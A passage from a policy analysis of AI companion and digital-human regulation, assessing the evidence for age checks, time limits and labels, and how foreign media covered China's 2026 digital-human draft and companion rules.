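A typed date of birth is a poor test of age. In 2022 the British regulator Ofcom found that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an adult age. Software that estimates age from a face is harder to fool, but in a 2024 evaluation by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, even the most accurate programs were off by an average of about three years on one set of photographs. That is accurate enough to tell a 10-year-old from an adult, but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

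Stricter age checks can send users to less strict services. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (David Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines American laws that require age checks on pornography sites. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a leading site that didn't comply rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The data cover all ages, and many of the people searching may have been adults who didn't want to show identification. A companion service with strict checks could lose users to a less careful rival in the same way.

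China's limits on video games are the closest precedent for time limits on AI companions. From 2019, minors could play for 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. Since September 2021, they have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies must check players' real identities.

David Zendle of the University of York and colleagues tested the 2019 limits using data on more than seven billion hours of play. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), they report that accounts became 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week. The data didn't identify players' ages, so an increase among adults could have hidden a fall among children. The data also predate the much stricter 2021 rule.

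Company figures look far better. Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time in its Chinese games fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% in September 2021. But this counts only accounts that Tencent recognised as minors'. Children who play on a relative's account are counted as adults, and some children rented adult accounts online. Tencent added face checks to catch them, which suggests that it took the problem seriously.

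The gaming limits probably reduced play by children who used their own accounts, but the available data can't show by how much. The effects of California's daily limit under Adam's Law and the time limits in China's minors' mode will be similarly hard to measure. If regulators judge these limits by companies' counts of known minors, they will wrongly count every child who passes as an adult as a success.

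### Which provisions have evidence behind them?

In the table, direct evidence comes from tests of the measure itself or something very close to it. Indirect evidence concerns the behaviour that a rule targets or a similar rule in another field.

| Provision | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visible deepfake labels in the EU and China | Direct | Prominent warnings reduce a fake's influence but don't remove it |
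| Hidden marks and platform checks | Direct on labelling; none on harm | Platforms labelled 61% of marked test uploads |
| New York's notice in advertisements | Direct on awareness | More viewers know that AI was involved; the advertisement works as well as before |
| The April draft's permanent "digital human" notice | Indirect | Labels can work, but there is no comparison with an opening notice |
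| Notices that a chatbot is AI | Direct on trust and advice; none on attachment | No detectable effect |
| Break reminders after two or three hours | None | Unknown |
| Bans on guilt and pressure when users leave | Indirect | The tactics prolong conversations in experiments |
| Limits on simulated affection | Indirect | Relationship-seeking models increase attachment |
| Daily time limits for minors | Indirect | China's gaming limits had uncertain effects |
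| Age checks | Indirect | Stricter checks in other fields moved some users to other sites |
| Bans on virtual partners for minors | None | Surveys link companionship with loneliness but can't show the cause |

Weak evidence is not always a reason to delay regulation. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) compares companion bots with drugs and medical devices, which companies must prove safe before they sell them. The comparison is useful for products aimed at children because companies hold the data and can run the tests.

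But legislators should also consider how much harm a rule would do if it turned out to be useless. A ban on guilt-tripping a child who wants to log off would do users almost no harm, so indirect evidence is enough to justify it. Requiring every adult to prove their age takes away privacy from millions of people, and needs a stronger justification than surveys can provide.

### What has changed since the laws took effect?

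There appears to be no data comparing users' well-being or dependence before and after the rules took effect in China (July 2026), California (January 2026) or New York, whose law is older. The available figures measure what companies and officials did, such as how many AI characters they removed. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reports that Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours a day and moved to end their open-ended chats, but the company has published no results showing whether these teenagers became better off.

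Future data from China will be hard to interpret. Three large assistants closed their character features around the time the Companion Measures took effect, so a change in users' mood could be due to the reminders or to the loss of a companion. California's first annual reports are due in July 2027, but they will cover crisis protocols and referrals, not loneliness or hours of use.

American states require reminders at different intervals, which allows a better test. Once these laws are all in force, a company could compare similar teenagers in states with hourly and three-hourly reminders, measuring how long they chat and how they feel afterwards. It could also randomly vary the wording of the reminders within each state.

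JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, recommends reviewing the impact of chatbot laws after they take effect. This review will need usage data that companies have little reason to share. Legislators should require large services to give independent researchers anonymised data on hours of use by age group, how often users continue after a reminder, and how many suspected minors fail an age check.

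## Did foreign coverage describe the Chinese draft correctly?

Foreign reports were mostly right about the April draft's best-known provisions, which were the label, consent to the use of a likeness, and the ban on virtual partners for under-18s. They were less reliable on its legal status, its political content bans and its clauses promoting the industry. Futurism, an American technology site, also discussed the draft alongside harms linked to text chatbots, which the draft mostly wouldn't cover.

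### How the story travelled

The CAC published the draft on Friday, 3 April 2026. MLex's *China proposes rules for digital virtual-human services* (2026), an English summary for subscribers to the regulatory news service, is time-stamped 09:01 GMT that day. The report that reached the general public was Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026). Aaj TV (2026) in Pakistan republished it under the same headline at 3:25 p.m. local time (10:25 GMT). Futurism credits Reuters with the first English report. That may be wrong, because MLex's time stamp is earlier than Aaj TV's, but Reuters could have sent out its story well before Aaj TV used it.

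News sites in Kenya and Vietnam reprinted the story the next day. The word "bans" in its headline made the draft sound like law. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran the same text under a more accurate Reuters headline, *China proposes labelling digital humans and banning virtual intimacy for minors* (2026), but illustrated it with a humanoid robot. The draft covers only figures in a non-physical world, so it would not apply to that robot.

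China's English-language state media followed, with China Daily on 6 April and CGTN on 10 April. Attack of the Fanboy, an American video game site, then rewrote CGTN's article under the title *As US bulldozes laws to make way for AI takeover*.

Some reports left out part or all of the draft's political bans. Reuters listed bans on inciting subversion of state power, promoting secession and undermining national unity. CGTN mentioned content that harms national security or promotes extremism, but not subversion or secession. Attack of the Fanboy left out political content and presented the draft to its American readers as a child safety measure with some rules on impersonation.

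CGTN also misreported OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT users. It wrote that OpenAI estimated about 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of self-harming behaviour. In the figures OpenAI published in October 2025, 0.07% was the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share whose conversations explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent was 0.15%. Attack of the Fanboy repeated CGTN's claim about self-harm without the number.

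### Futurism's account of the draft

The opening of Wilkins's Futurism article, *China Cracking Down on the Types of AI That Are Tearing America Apart*, closely resembles CGTN's. Both say that AI personalities will "soon" need labels and that programs that "could harm children or lead to addiction" face a ban. Wilkins credits Reuters and Xinhua but not CGTN. It isn't clear which article came first, so the similarity doesn't show who borrowed from whom.

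| Futurism's claim | What the draft provides | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies must put prominent "digital human" labels on AI-generated characters | Providers, service users and platforms must all show the label, even if a human performer controls the figure | Correct but incomplete |
| Nobody may copy another person without consent | The same, though the Civil Code already requires consent | Correct, but not new |
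| Companies may not offer under-18s "virtual intimate relationships" | The same | Correct |
| Programs that could lead to addiction face a ban | A ban on inducing addiction in minors; for users generally, a duty to warn about addictive use | Too broad |
| The rules will "soon" apply | Still no final text in early December | Premature |
| The rules must first pass "a rigorous public comment period" | The CAC collects comments and then decides for itself | Misleading |
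| Violators face punishment under existing laws, and civil liability | Also the draft's own fines, of up to 200,000 yuan | Incomplete |

"Soon" was a reasonable guess in April, because CAC drafts often become law. Wilkins also calls the rules a draft, so a careful reader could see that they weren't yet in force. But a draft doesn't have to pass a public consultation. Nobody votes, and the CAC may adopt a draft that most comments opposed.

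The omission of the draft's bans on political content is more serious, because Wilkins had read the Reuters report that lists them. Wilkins finds it "refreshing" to see such safeguards at the national level, and in an earlier article called China's way of regulating AI companies "sorely needed" elsewhere. An American reader can't judge that recommendation without knowing that the same draft restricts what a digital human may say about the state. The labels and consent rules would work without those restrictions, so a reader who knew about the restrictions could reject them and still admire those rules.

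The article also leaves out the clauses that promote the industry, although GMT8 Press had put them in its headline. Wilkins contrasts China's safeguards with an American government "building the runway" for AI companies, but China's government is promoting AI too. The draft encourages the use of digital humans, and Reuters mentioned that the country's new five-year policy blueprint calls for adopting AI aggressively throughout the economy.

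Wilkins also leaves out a provision that would have helped the argument. According to CGTN, when a government body or court uses digital humans, the provider must maintain human oversight and preserve citizens' right to refuse automated interaction. On paper, this protects people from the state's own use of the technology. An American reader might find that more striking than another labeling requirement.

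### Futurism's comparison with the United States

The American harms in the article come mainly from conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT. The April draft wouldn't apply to a text conversation, because there is no human figure on screen. Wilkins chose a good subject but should have compared it with the companion draft of December 2025, the Chinese text that addressed this danger.

Wilkins reports that OpenAI faced eight lawsuits "as recently as January", five of them involving suicide. These numbers match the suit by Adam Raine's parents and the seven that followed in November 2025, but they appear to leave out at least one other. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) mentions a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. The mother's estate filed it in December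 2025, so the total by January was at least nine.

The claims in these suits are all allegations, as Wilkins acknowledges when giving the number, but the rest of the article is less careful. It states as fact that relationships with AI have led to a broad range of harms, and its headline describes AI as "tearing America apart". The article's only evidence for that description is the lawsuits and deaths. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. California has since named Adam's Law after him, which shows that legislators took the danger seriously but doesn't establish what caused his death.

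Wilkins calls strict, Chinese-style federal regulation "an extreme longshot", at least under the current administration. For companion chatbots, that forecast has held so far, since Congress has passed no law on them. But the article gives the impression that Washington had done nothing, although President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025 and the FTC was already questioning chatbot companies about children.

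Congress was also considering stricter proposals than Wilkins suggests. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for under-18s, which goes further than China's ban on virtual partners and relatives. Neither it nor the other federal bills on chatbots and digital replicas have become law, though by late August the House had passed one chatbot bill and Senate committees had approved others. "Longshot" was therefore a fair description of the chances of a broad regulatory system like China's, but too pessimistic about rules for children, which have support in both parties.

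Wilkins's biggest omission on the American side is state law. New York and California already had AI companion laws in force when Wilkins wrote. Both required crisis referrals, which address suicide more directly than a "digital human" label does. Leaving out the states isn't strictly an error, because Wilkins was comparing national governments, but readers in those two states could easily have concluded that no such law protected them.

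American law may even have influenced the Chinese companion draft. Singer and Sheehan point out that SB 243 and the draft share several requirements, such as reminders to take a break. They think this might not be a coincidence, because Chinese AI policy specialists follow American regulation closely and often adapt parts of it. They offer no direct proof that the CAC copied anything, but the timing is consistent with that, since both state laws came before the Chinese draft.

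### Control, protection or growth?

Reuters presented the draft as part of "Beijing's efforts to maintain control" as AI advances. The draft's political bans support that description, but Reuters attached it to the provisions on consent and on using avatars to get past identity checks. Those provisions are weak evidence of political control, since Western governments also try to prevent impersonation and account fraud. The bans on subversion and secession, which Reuters reported in its next paragraph, are much better evidence.

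The report also understated the rule on sexual and violent content. It said providers were "advised" to prevent and resist such content, but the draft requires them to do so. China Daily overstated the rule when Li (2026), in *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, reported that the draft "prohibits" such content.

Reports also conflict on whether providers must intervene when a user is at risk of suicide. Reuters wrote that the draft encourages them to, while CGTN wrote that it requires them to. If the draft only encourages intervention, providers would face no penalty under it for failing to intervene, though the Companion Measures already require intervention for emotional companions.

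CGTN's main theme was the protection of children, and it cited the deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer III in the United States. This concern seems genuine rather than propaganda about a rival country, because Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions also often cite the Character.AI case, and that China had not yet had such a widely publicised case of its own. But child protection is too narrow a description of the whole draft. Most of the duties on labels, data, logs and algorithm filing apply whatever the age of the audience, and CGTN's own list of main points starts with digital impersonation.

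China Daily focused on orderly growth. Li quotes Du Cuilan, deputy director of China's national computer emergency response centre, who warned that digital humans are "highly deceptive and realistic" and could spread rumours or incite crime. Du also praised the draft for leaving the industry room to grow. This account is better than Futurism's in that it mentions support for digital humans in public services and explains that people who use an avatar have duties of their own. But Li leaves out the bans on subversion and secession, and a foreign reader wouldn't learn from Du's general reference to national security that the draft restricts political speech.

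MLex's *China issues draft rules to tighten oversight of AI virtual humans* (2026) describes a "dual approach" that promotes the technology while tightening the rules on it. This fits the draft better than a description of control or growth alone. The CAC clearly wants more digital humans, as long as it can find out who runs them and stop them from saying certain things.

Singer and Sheehan interpret the companion draft more broadly, as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance beyond its early focus on internet content controls, towards harms such as addiction and suicide. They wrote in February, before the April draft existed, but their argument partly fits that draft too, because deleting a performer's face scans when she withdraws consent has little to do with censorship.

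The April draft is weaker evidence for this expansion than the companion rules, because China's deep synthesis provisions had covered synthetic faces and voices since January 2023. Singer and Sheehan are right that the CAC now regulates more kinds of harm, but it isn't censoring less, since the draft would extend the duty to review content to people who use avatars.

### Birth rates and "bans" in July

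When the Companion Measures took effect in July, a different explanation, China's low birthrate, dominated some American coverage. Fox Business drew on a Wall Street Journal report for *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026). In *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026), a repost on ChinaTechNews, Sheehan suggests that officials dislike the idea of chatbot relationships that could take many people "out of the marriage market". Futurism presented this concern as a definite cause. The full headline of *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) includes the words "Because Not Enough Babies Are Being Born".

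Sheehan's suggestion is plausible, and the ban on damaging users' real relationships is consistent with it. But the CAC gave other reasons, such as harm to minors. The strictest rule, on virtual partners, applies only to under-18s, who are too young to marry in China (the legal age is 20 for women and 22 for men). A government mainly worried about births would have more reason to restrict virtual partners for people in their twenties, but the Measures allow them for that age group. The birth rate may be one motive among several, so "because" is too strong.

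The New York Sun published *China Bans AI Companion Bots, Millions Bid Farewell to Virtual Partners* (Curl, 2026) the day after the Measures took effect. The headline was wrong, because China had banned virtual partners only for minors. Many adults also lost theirs, but that was because large companies had closed the features.

Futurism obscures differences of this kind by repeatedly using the word "crackdown". It has used the word for both the April draft, which isn't law, and the Companion Measures, which are binding. In September, *Top Chinese Court Issues Sweeping Legal Crackdown on AI Deepfakes* (Wilkins, 2026) used it for the Supreme People's Court's guidelines. Those guidelines create no new law, and some of them help AI developers.

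The word fits best in *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year's Worth of Microdramas* (Landymore, 2026), published on 6 December. China's broadcasting regulator reported removing 195,000 very short online dramas as vulgar, 280,000 as formulaic, and 42,000 for using people's faces or voices without permission. Landymore writes that such an intervention would seem "unthinkable in Western societies". That is true of deleting dramas for predictable plots, but much less true of removing the 42,000, since Western laws also give people remedies against unauthorised copies of their faces and voices.

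### How often did reporters confuse the two texts?

Vague descriptions that could fit either the April draft or the companion rules were more common than outright confusion between the two. Among nine outlets that covered the draft in English in April, only Tech Jacks Solutions clearly attributed one text's provisions to the other. The other eight were Reuters, MLex, China Daily, Science and Technology Daily, CGTN, Futurism, Attack of the Fanboy and Noqta. The nine aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common the mistake was across all foreign coverage.

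Around the first week of April, Tech Jacks Solutions cited a Mayer Brown analysis as its source for the "digital human" label and the consent rule. But Mayer Brown was writing about the companion draft, two days before the CAC published the draft that contains those provisions. A company that followed the Tech Jacks article could have planned to label a text-only chatbot that doesn't need the label, and overlooked the companion draft's rules on dependence.

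Four other outlets did not clearly distinguish digital humans from AI companions. Noqta defined digital humans as AI personas that can form "ongoing relationships", which describes a companion and omits the human appearance that the draft's definition depends on. It also called the draft one of the world's first attempts to regulate how people and AI interact, although New York's companion law was already in force. CGTN and Attack of the Fanboy introduced the draft mainly through AI's ability to form emotional bonds, and Futurism through deaths linked to chatbots. The confusion is partly understandable, because the draft does ban virtual partners for minors.

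Translation made the two sets of rules easier to confuse. English reports call the subject of the April draft "digital humans", "virtual humans" or "digital virtual persons". GMT8 Press uses "Digital Virtual Personal Information Services", which sounds like a privacy law. The companion rules appear as rules on "human-like", "anthropomorphic" or "interactive" AI. The Chinese titles are hard to mix up because the April draft's contains 数字虚拟人 (digital virtual human) and the companion rules' contains 拟人化互动 (human-like interaction). If an English report gives neither title, readers can still check which rules it means by who it says issued them. The CAC published the April draft alone and issued the final Companion Measures with four other government bodies.
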